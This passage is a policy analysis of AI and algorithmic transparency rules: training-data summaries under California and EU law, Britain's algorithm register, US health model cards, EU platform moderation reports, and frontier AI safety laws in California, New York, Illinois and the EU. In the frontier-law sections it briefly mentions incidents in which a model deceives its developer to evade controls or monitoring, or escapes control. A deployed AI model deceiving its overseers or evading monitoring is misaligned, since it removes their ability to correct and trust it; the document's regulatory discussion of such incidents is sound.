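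Google's two sets of documents show most clearly what the template added. In its California statement, which covers products from Ads to YouTube, Google acknowledges that datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information, but readers can't tell which product used which data. In Europe, Google had to identify models. The AI Accountability Lab complained that Google grouped different models into families, but a family is still much narrower than everything Google offers. Anthropic and Mistral published separate European summaries for models in the same family, and these often revealed differences.

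The EU template has also made omissions visible. Researchers could establish that the domain lists were missing because the form has a field for them. A reader of a California summary may suspect that it is too thin, but can't cite a missing list of websites as a violation, because "sources or owners" could require only the phrase "publicly available data" or a list of a thousand names.

These advantages are modest, and some of the difference may come from the threat of European fines. The evidence is also uneven, because nobody has graded the California postings on the lab's scale and developers may have revised them since Shen and colleagues read them. Developers also rank differently in the two evaluations. Anthropic's posting was the fullest in California, but its European summaries scored lower for usefulness than Google's or xAI's.

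### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court to block AB 2013. According to Shen and colleagues, it argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, by forcing it to give up trade secrets, and the First Amendment, by compelling it to speak. Its complaint describes a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap to its training methods. xAI also argued that the law doesn't explain how the information would help consumers, which would leave competitors as the main beneficiaries.

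A district judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defended the ruling by arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the refusal. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no published decision as of 28 November. The refusal is preliminary, so the constitutional questions remain open.

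The other developers' thin disclosures weaken xAI's argument about trade secrets. If OpenAI's few general sentences satisfy the law, xAI could write similar ones without telling a competitor anything useful. xAI has also published two European summaries, so it can't claim in California that the information in them is secret.

xAI has a reasonable reply. California has never confirmed that those postings comply, and a future attorney general could read "sources or owners of the datasets" as requiring names. The European summaries don't settle the matter either, because the template lets developers withhold the names of licensors and of private datasets that aren't publicly known, and California's wording contains no such exception.

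The same disclosures also support xAI's other argument, because the less a "high-level summary" has to contain, the harder it is for California to show that consumers benefit from it. The state could defend the law by accepting a narrow reading of what developers must disclose, but if a court adopted that reading, the state would find it difficult to demand better summaries later. A template that marked some information as confidential, as the European one does, would have given both sides a clearer question to argue about.

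### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data transparency tend to fail in three ways. The required disclosures don't match the law's aims (the specification gap), nobody makes sure that they are complete and true (the enforcement gap), and publishing them doesn't change what developers do (the impact gap).

The specification gap affects both laws. Shen and colleagues match each aim with the least disclosure that would achieve it. A general description is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model's training data included personal information. An illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used her drawing needs what they call membership access, a service that checks whether a particular work is in the training data. Neither law requires such a service. In California, she might learn a dataset's source and collection period. In Europe, she could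 learn that a developer had crawled her website, but only if the site ranked in the top 10% and the developer published the list.

The Commission partly anticipated this problem by recommending that a developer tell rightsholders, on request, whether it used content from domains outside the published list. This would come close to membership access for whole websites, but it is voluntary, and it isn't clear whether any developer offers it.

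The paper's criticism of enforcement fits AB 2013 better than the AI Act. The lack of a dedicated enforcer didn't stop three large developers from publishing in California, but it probably affected how much they wrote. A detailed summary can give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit that would cost a developer far more than a $2,500 penalty, just as a low impact ratio can expose a New York employer to a discrimination claim. Developers have the same incentive to disclose little in Europe, which may be why even the threat of large fines hasn't led them to publish a list of domains.

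Neither law solves the problem of checking whether a summary is true. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, and can produce passages that weren't in its training data, so outsiders can't reliably test a summary by prompting the model. The AI Office can demand documents but has ruled out checking individual works. American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, are a discouraging precedent. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% were mislabeled for vitamin A and C content. The two federal food regulators later abandoned random sampling.

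The impact gap is the hardest to test this early. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers will put much pressure on developers, because most large models train on as much of the internet as possible and buyers have few alternatives. They also warn about over-reporting. When American law required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because reporting too much was less risky than reporting too little. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects it from being accused of concealment, but gives copyright holders nothing to act on.

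There is little public evidence that copyright holders have used summaries under either law to enforce their rights. However, the AI Accountability Lab has compiled a list of specific omissions in the scattered and often evasive European summaries, and it is sharing its findings with the AI Office. Shen and colleagues think disclosure laws should be designed for intermediaries like the lab, and a standard form makes the lab's work much easier.

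Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions and a central portal where developers complete the summary online and anyone can find it. The Commission has said it aims to offer the template as an online form. Such a form could reject a summary that reported crawling but omitted the domains, and it could require the version of Common Crawl if the Commission added a field for it.

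## Standard forms for government, health and platform algorithms

Governments sometimes introduce a standard form and a duty to report at different times, which gives some idea of what each adds. Britain had a form for describing government algorithms for two years before it announced that central departments would have to fill it in. The EU's largest online platforms had been publishing compulsory reports on content moderation for almost two years before they had to use a template. The EU's training data template allowed no such comparison, because developers faced the form and the duty at almost the same time. American developers of health software also received both at once, and both may soon be removed.

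### Britain's register of government algorithms

British public bodies have been able to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since early 2022. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the form has two tiers: a plain-language summary for the public and more detailed information for experts. An update in March 2024 separated the questions about models from those about datasets. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) explains that this made the form easier to use for off-the-shelf models with several uses. The government opened a new online repository for the records at the same time.

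The standard covers tools that influence decisions affecting the public and tools that deal with people directly. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives two examples: software that scores people to help a department decide whether they qualify for benefits, and a chatbot that answers questions on a council's website.

In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to publish records. In December, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which organisations and tools the requirement covered. Organisations can withhold some information, for example if publishing it could endanger safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a system. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard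 guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to publish records, so the council in the example could run its chatbot without publishing one.

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

The first two figures come from Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reported 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That implies only six records were published in more than two years of voluntary use. The later counts come from the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*. The latter found that the 136 records came from 73 public bodies.

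Public bodies published about one record every five months while the form was voluntary, and more than four a month in the year to May 2025. The update and the new repository may have helped, but the form changed little, so most of the increase probably came from the duty to publish and the staff time that departments then gave to it.

Nobody outside government knows what share of its algorithms the 136 records cover. The government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every tool covered by the rules that it had identified in its departments as of March that year. The OECD reports that it did so. But a department could meet this target without publishing a record for a tool it had overlooked or had decided was not influential enough to count. The target also excluded the public bodies attached to departments.

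In *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, the British legal charity Public Law Project criticised the lack of a legally enforceable duty. The charity had compiled its own register of more than fifty automated systems in the public sector through investigative research such as freedom of information requests. It welcomed the 2024 announcement but wanted Parliament to put the requirement into law. It also wanted public bodies to tell people when an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them, with an explanation and a link to the published records.

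The growth since then suggests that central government can get departments to publish records by instructing them to, without a statute. The charity's objection still matters, because a later government could drop the requirement by changing its policy, and someone affected by an unrecorded tool has little means of making a department publish a record. The proposal to notify people is at least as important, because someone refused a benefit is unlikely to search a repository for software she doesn't know exists.

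The quality of the records is less well evidenced than their number. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists an evaluation, dated March 2026, of how well the records increase public understanding and trust, and describes it as an analysis of published records. Such an analysis can show whether the writing is clear and the fields are complete, but measuring understanding requires asking members of the public what they learned.

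Australia's experience shows the risk of relying on counts of published records. Its government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many departments and agencies had not made their statements easy to find or informative. The British repository largely solves the first problem by making records easy to find, but it can't ensure that they are informative.

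### Model cards for American health software

American hospitals use predictive software inside electronic health records, for example to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. A federal rule, HTI-1, finalized in late 2023, requires developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply in certified health software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes these as standard categories of information on how developers built, validated and maintained the tool. The set is often called a model card. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive.

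HTI-1 specifies in unusual detail what developers must disclose. It is also fairly easy to tell which software the rule covers, because coverage depends on certification, which software needs to qualify for incentives in federal programmes. A developer can't avoid the rule by claiming that doctors give its tool little weight, as a New York employer can with hiring software. But a tool that a hospital builds itself or buys separately may fall outside the rule, even if doctors rely on it more than on certified software.

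By mid-January 2026 the federal health department had proposed removing the model card requirement. The proposal, HTI-5, would abolish 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software and revise seven more. One revision would "fully remove" the model cards, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary by ONC, the federal office responsible for the programme. The office wants to reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

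The last of these reasons is serious, because a form with 31 entries that nobody reads wastes money. But developers might leave the entries blak or fill them with phrases that would suit any product, or hospitals might put well-completed model cards in a menu that no doctor opens. Better checking would address the first two problems and better software design the third, while repeal would also remove the cards that worked.

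Clinical utility may also be too narrow a standard. A doctor seeing a patient has little time to read how a developer validated its software, but a hospital committee choosing between two products has much more time, and could reject one that the developer had never tested on patients like the hospital's. If committees use the cards this way, doctors may benefit even if they don't read them.

California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal. The comparison supports a standard layout, which lets buyers find the same information in the same place. It offers less assurance that model cards would be accurate, because American regulators found that many food labels were wrong when they tested them in 1994.

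HTI-5 was still a proposal on 6 August 2026. If the department adopts it, developers could keep publishing the information for their existing products with little effort, because they have already compiled it. If most withdrew it anyway, that would be good evidence that they had published it only because they had to.

### Platform reports before the template

Large online platforms use software to find and remove much of the content that breaks their rules. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to report on this work, including how often their automated systems make mistakes. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists reports from October 2023 onwards for most of these platforms. Almost all of them were therefore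 publishing before the template existed, so it could improve only the content of their reports.

Since September 2023, platforms have also had to send the Commission a statement of reasons each time they restrict a user's content, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. The platforms' reports give totals for many of the same decisions. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's totals with its individual statements, which was impossible with insurers' letters or credit notices.

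Early comparisons found large discrepancies between platforms' own reports and their database entries. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined eight social networks. Facebook's first report attributed 94% of its content removals to automation, and Instagram's 98%, but neither platform had marked any database entry as fully automated. TikTok reported that it had removed 45% of non-advertising content automatically, but the database figure was 95%. Snapchat had recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that the EU's member states approve to report illegal content, before any had been approved. It had apparently confused them with its own programme of the same name.

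The free-form reports were also hard to compare. *Counting without accountability* (2025), an analysis by the Berlin research institute HIIG, covers the 2024 reports of seven platforms, each of which had invented its own categories of illegal content. Facebook put about 45% of users' notices under "other illegal content". It also reported government orders by country in one table and by subject in another, so readers couldn't tell, for example, how many orders about terrorism had come from Italy.

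*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) examines Instagram's first four reports. In the first, 71.4 million of 76.3 million removals had no named category. The second report added a category for spam, which accounted for most of the removals in that report, and by the fourth only about 2% had no named category. Instagram made this improvement without a compulsory template. But the total number of removals fell by 91% over the four reports, and Instagram didn't explain why. Differences in the length of the reporting periods could explain only part of the fall.

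Instagram and TikTok had also chosen different measures of error. Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, and TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6%. Nobody could tell from these figures which company's software made more mistakes.

### What the template changed

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced the free-form reports with machine-readable spreadsheets. Platforms had to use them from 1 July 2025, and the largest published their first reports in the new format by the end of February 2026. The template has eight sections for figures and one for written answers of up to 5,000 characters each.

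The regulation standardizes many small choices that companies used to make for themselves. A platform must count two notices if two people report the same video, and one order and ten items if a single government order lists ten posts. Companies must report median response times in hours, and may count a moderator as competent in a language only at level B2 or above on the European scale. The regulation also sets categories of illegal content that match those in the database, and a company that uses "other" must describe what it means.

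HIIG expected these changes to improve comparability. Its objection that the template no longer covers what platforms do about users' notices is only partly right, because platforms must state how many actions they took after notices and whether they relied on the law or their own rules. They don't have to state whether they deleted a post, blocked it in one country or made it less visible, although they must give such details when they act on their own initiative. They also don't have to explain why they acted on some notices and rejected others. In the first half of 2024, Snapchat received 82,011 notices about false information and deleted 106 pieces of content, and reporting a similar pair of numbers would also meet the new template's requirements.

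The template quickly made the reports easier to use. Maynard's blog post *New* presents a public dashboard that combines the first harmonised reports from 30 services, with a warning about the limits of comparing them. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives the example of comparing how often platforms act against scams or cyber violence.

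### Whether the new reports were more accurate

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) repeated the comparison with the database for the same eight networks. They collected all 630 million statements of reasons that the networks submitted for the second half of 2025. The 2025 totals in the table cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules. The report's figure comes first and the database's second.

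| Platform | 2023 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Heavy automation in the report, no fully automated decisions in the database | Same mismatch; 172 million actions against 184 million |
| Instagram | Same as Facebook | Same mismatch; 56 million against 53 million |
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic, against 95% | Similar automated shares; 259 million against 169 million |
| X | Much automation in the report, none in the database | Almost none in the database; 21 million against zero |
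| LinkedIn | 99% automatic detection, against 85% | 4 million against 150,000 |
| Pinterest | The most consistent platform | Very different automated shares; 184 million against 169 million |
| Snapchat | Report too general for most comparisons | 20 million against 690,000 |
| YouTube | Broadly consistent | 30 million against 170,000 for users' content; advertising totals agree |

The template did not make the two accounts agree. In 2023 the reports differed so much that Trujillo and colleagues couldn't make every comparison for every platform, so the results don't show that reporting got worse. A common format also reveals mismatches that were previously hidden. The two accounts may count slightly different things, and the researchers can't tell which is more accurate or what caused the gaps.

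Some mismatches are probably too large to come from small differences in counting. Snapchat recorded 1.76 million actions in the database as responses to notices of illegal content, but only 2,961 in its report. X's report was detailed and mostly consistent, but its database entries described nearly all the affected content as "synthetic media" that people had found and removed manually on the day it appeared. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the reports and the database entries.

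Platforms also broke some of the template's simplest instructions. They must state the accuracy of their automated systems for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram did so, but X covered only seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. YouTube was supposed to enter its number of users in each country but linked to a PDF instead. The PDF listed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has a population of 18 million.

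These were first attempts at a new form, and the second round, published in August 2026, may be better. But Facebook, Instagram and X's entries on automation have had the same faults since 2023, so the newness of the form doesn't excuse them.

### Completed fields that told readers little

Platforms must now report three measures of their moderation software. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught. The table gives some results.

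| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, users' content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertising | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |

The figures in YouTube's first row are mathematically possible, though they look like a mistake. When most content is harmless, software that flags almost nothing can still have high accuracy. Suppose a million videos include 10,000 that break the rules, and the software catches 15 of them and wrongly flags two harmless ones. Its precision is 15 out of 17, or 88%, and its recall is 0.15%. Its accuracy is 99%, because it correctly left nearly all the harmless videos alone.

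Recall depends on which items a company tests, so these figures don't show that YouTube's software misses nearly everything or that Snapchat's is far better. To measure recall properly, a platform needs people to review a sample of all its content, including posts the software ignored. A company that tests only posts somebody has already flagged will usually get a much higher figure. The regulation names the measures but leaves the choice of sample to each platform, which must describe its method in a written answer. Platforms are also instructed to report recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally, because the software caught everything in that group and recall would always be 100%.

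New York's impact ratio had a similar weakness, because the city prescribed a formula but let auditors choose much of the data. The template is still better than having one company report an overturn rate and another an accuracy rate. Readers can at least see that YouTube's two recall figures are implausibly far apart and ask what YouTube measured.

The template's wording may also explain some of the confusion about automation. One column heading refers to measures taken after "detection with solely automated means", but the instructions are to count measures taken "solely using automated means". If software finds 90 posts and removes 30 of them by itself, while employees review and remove the other 60, the answer would be 90 going by the heading and 30 going by the instructions. The database has a separate category for partly automated decisions, which this column lacks.

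### Checking the form before publication

A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, described the Act's reporting as "a ritualistic process that prioritises form over substance", but also argued that comparing the reports could be very valuable. The 2026 results support both points. Platforms filled in a detailed form with figures that contradicted their own records, and the form helped outsiders discover the contradictions.

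Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report before publication. This would catch a missing language, a country code in the wrong column or a link where a number should be, without new law. The Commission would still have to define more clearly what "solely automated" means and which posts belong in a test of recall. The researchers also want room for exceptions, so that a platform that can't identify languages could report by country and say so in a standard way.

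The Commission could go further, because it holds the database and can download the reports. Twice a year it could compare the two and require a written explanation wherever the totals differed by more than, say, 10%. Companies can already publish corrected versions under the regulation. This check wouldn't find decisions that a platform had left out of both the database and its report, but it would have flagged Snapchat's 2,961 actions and X's missing 21 million within weeks.

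## What frontier AI laws fix and what they leave to developers

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models now have to describe how they handle severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules since 2 August 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all four, the developer writes its own safety plan and then has to follow it, much as American meat processors do under their management-based rule. But regulators have no separate record to check the developer's account against, unlike the European Commission, which has one for online platforms. The US federal government also examines some models before release, under an arrangement it has kept largely secret.

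The table compares these rules. "Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Rule | Scope | Content | Form | Method | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Ten framework topics, eleven items in a model report | Open | Open | Attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, plus registration | Same topics, "in detail" | Open, except for registration | Open | New state office; attorney general can sue |
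| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Nearly the same | Machine-readable risk summaries | Open | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Framework, model report, technical documentation | Official form for the documentation | "State of the art", otherwise mostly open | AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases |
| US federal access | Leading models | Access to the model | Unpublished | Unpublished | The government does the testing |

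### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts training one on that scale. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore pass the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

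Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become large until January 2028. Until then it would have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The act does little to enforce even those duties, because the penalty clause in GovBuddy's copy of the full act, *SB 53*, mentions only large frontier developers.

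These numerical thresholds leave much less room for argument than New York City's definition of hiring software. But outsiders can't see how much computing power a developer used. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the law, it should aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

New York goes further by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state, which will publish a list of registered developers. Anyone will be able to see that a company is missing and ask why, which nobody could do with the city's employers.

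The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks.

### What SB 53 leaves open

A large frontier developer in California must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level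 help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model, which can be part of a longer system card. Besides the basic facts, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework.

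In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A State Assembly committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The committee's description is more accurate, because SB 53 standardises the subjects a developer must write about but lets each developer choose its own tests and threshold for danger.

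Two developers with identical models could both comply with SB 53 and still report very different test results. Suppose both treat a 50% success rate on a hard laboratory-planning task as a sign of danger, and the model succeeds in 20% of single attempts. The first developer gives the model one attempt per trial and reports 20%. The second gives it ten and counts a trial as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the model succeeds in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of those trials. A reader who saw only the summaries might conclude that the second model was far more dangerous.

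Developers are bound by the frameworks they write, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This rewards vagueness, because a promise to run "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and no one routinely checks the reports. Employees are probably the most likely to expose a false statement. The law protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

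### How New York and Illinois changed the Californian model

New York's first version of the RAISE Act was considerably stricter. It would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required a yearly independent audit, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

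The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed the ban, the audit and the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also stopped counting models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) unless those models pass the computing threshold themselves. Hochul's objection to vagueness was reasonable for the ban, because nobody had defined an unreasonable risk. It doesn't explain why the audit was dropped, and the new framework duty is hardly more specific about how to measure risk.

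The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from California's law in some useful ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A court could read New York's wording as requiring more, though developers will probably try to use the same document in both states. The office that administers New York's act can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, which California's agency cannot do, so New York could settle some of what the act leaves open without passing another law.

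How well New York uses this power will depend on its staff. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office made that hire in September 2026. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state also plans a centre for independent testing of frontier systems, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). If the centre gets access to the models, New York could compare a developer's test results with its own.

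Illinois restored the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duties to publish a framework and commission an audit begin on 1 January 2028. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) sets no later date for model reports, so that duty appears to start when the act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in these reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Without a common template, however, software might be able to open every developer's file but not compare the files.

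The Illinois auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get access to unredacted materials, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, any material departures from the law, and the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

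Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The shift is real but limited, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law, which includes following its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for the framework's tests. In the earlier example, an auditor could truthfully find that both developers had complied. Regulators aren't entitled to much more information than the public, because the act only requires the developer to send them the redacted report.

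### Incident reports

The three state laws share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this part of the definition.

A model's deception can count even if no one is injured, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, and thereby shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the increase is material.

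California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. All three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

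The reporting systems have fixed fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. These short reports are among the most standardised documents under the state laws, but the public can't see them because all three states exempt them from public records laws.

Each state will instead produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports may contain very little, because so few companies train frontier models that an agency may struggle to describe a single incident without revealing which company was involved.

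### How the EU Code of Practice works

The AI Act states the duties for models with systemic risk in a few sentences. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025.

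Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer that signs can rely on its measures to show that it complies with the AI Act. Others may show compliance in a different way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they must persuade the AI Office that their approach is adequate. In the summer of 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. American lenders can similarly rely on the two official methods for choosing reasons from a credit score to show that they comply with the rules that apply to them.

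The transparency chapter applies to developers of all general-purpose models, except some open-source ones without systemic risk. Its Model Documentation Form gives developers a standard way to record the technical information that the AI Act requires. The fields include the model's architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, the training process, and the computing power and energy used.

The form also specifies who may receive each item. For example, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while companies that build products on the model get only a broad size range. The developer gives the AI Office the documentation on request and has no duty to publish any of it. The public summary of training data is a separate document with its own template.

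The safety chapter is much less prescriptive about method. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework, follow it, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then repeatedly analyse and reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The chapter names kinds of evaluation, including benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but it doesn't prescribe a particular benchmark, a number of attempts or a passing score.

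The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) relies on the general principle that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard can become stricter as testing improves, without anyone amending the law. In Kaplow's terms, though, it leaves much of its content to be decided later, and a developer and the AI Office may disagree about whether last year's test is still good enough.

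A signatory must normally give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model in the EU. The report sets out how the developer assessed the risks, what it found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The requirement to give reasons is a significant advantage over SB 53, which mandates summaries of assessments and results but not an argument that the model is safe enough. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified.

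The Code also covers some incidents that the state laws do not. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if it causes no injury.

The AI Office can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, as they do for training data summaries. A signatory that ignores the Code doesn't automatically break the law, because the legal duty comes from the AI Act, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it has met that duty.

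### Who receives the documents

Much of the most detailed information goes only to regulators.

| Document | What the public gets | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| State frameworks and model reports | The published version, with any redactions | No automatic right to more |
| State reports on risks from internal use | Nothing | A summary, normally every three months |
| State incident reports | At most, anonymised totals | The report |
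| Illinois audit | A summary and the redacted report | The redacted report |
| EU framework and model report | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full document |
| EU model documentation | Nothing | The completed form, on request |

The state laws require a public model report only when a developer deploys a model by making it available to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore use its most capable model internally for months to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about it. The reports on internal use matter because they would give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule for sending the summaries, while in New York the office has to agree to the schedule.

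There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A detailed account of how a model got round its safeguards could help someone repeat it, and companies may report more candidly if competitors can't read what they submit. But confidentiality leaves all the checking to a few officials, who may lack the time or expertise. Different regulators could also each hold only part of the relevant information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

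The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers can still see where a developer has removed text, because it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The developer must also keep the full text for five years. But unlike Dun & Bradstreet after the European judgment, it doesn't have to submit the disputed material to an authority that decides how much to release.

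### Attempts to displace the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, but Illinois still passed its act a few months later.

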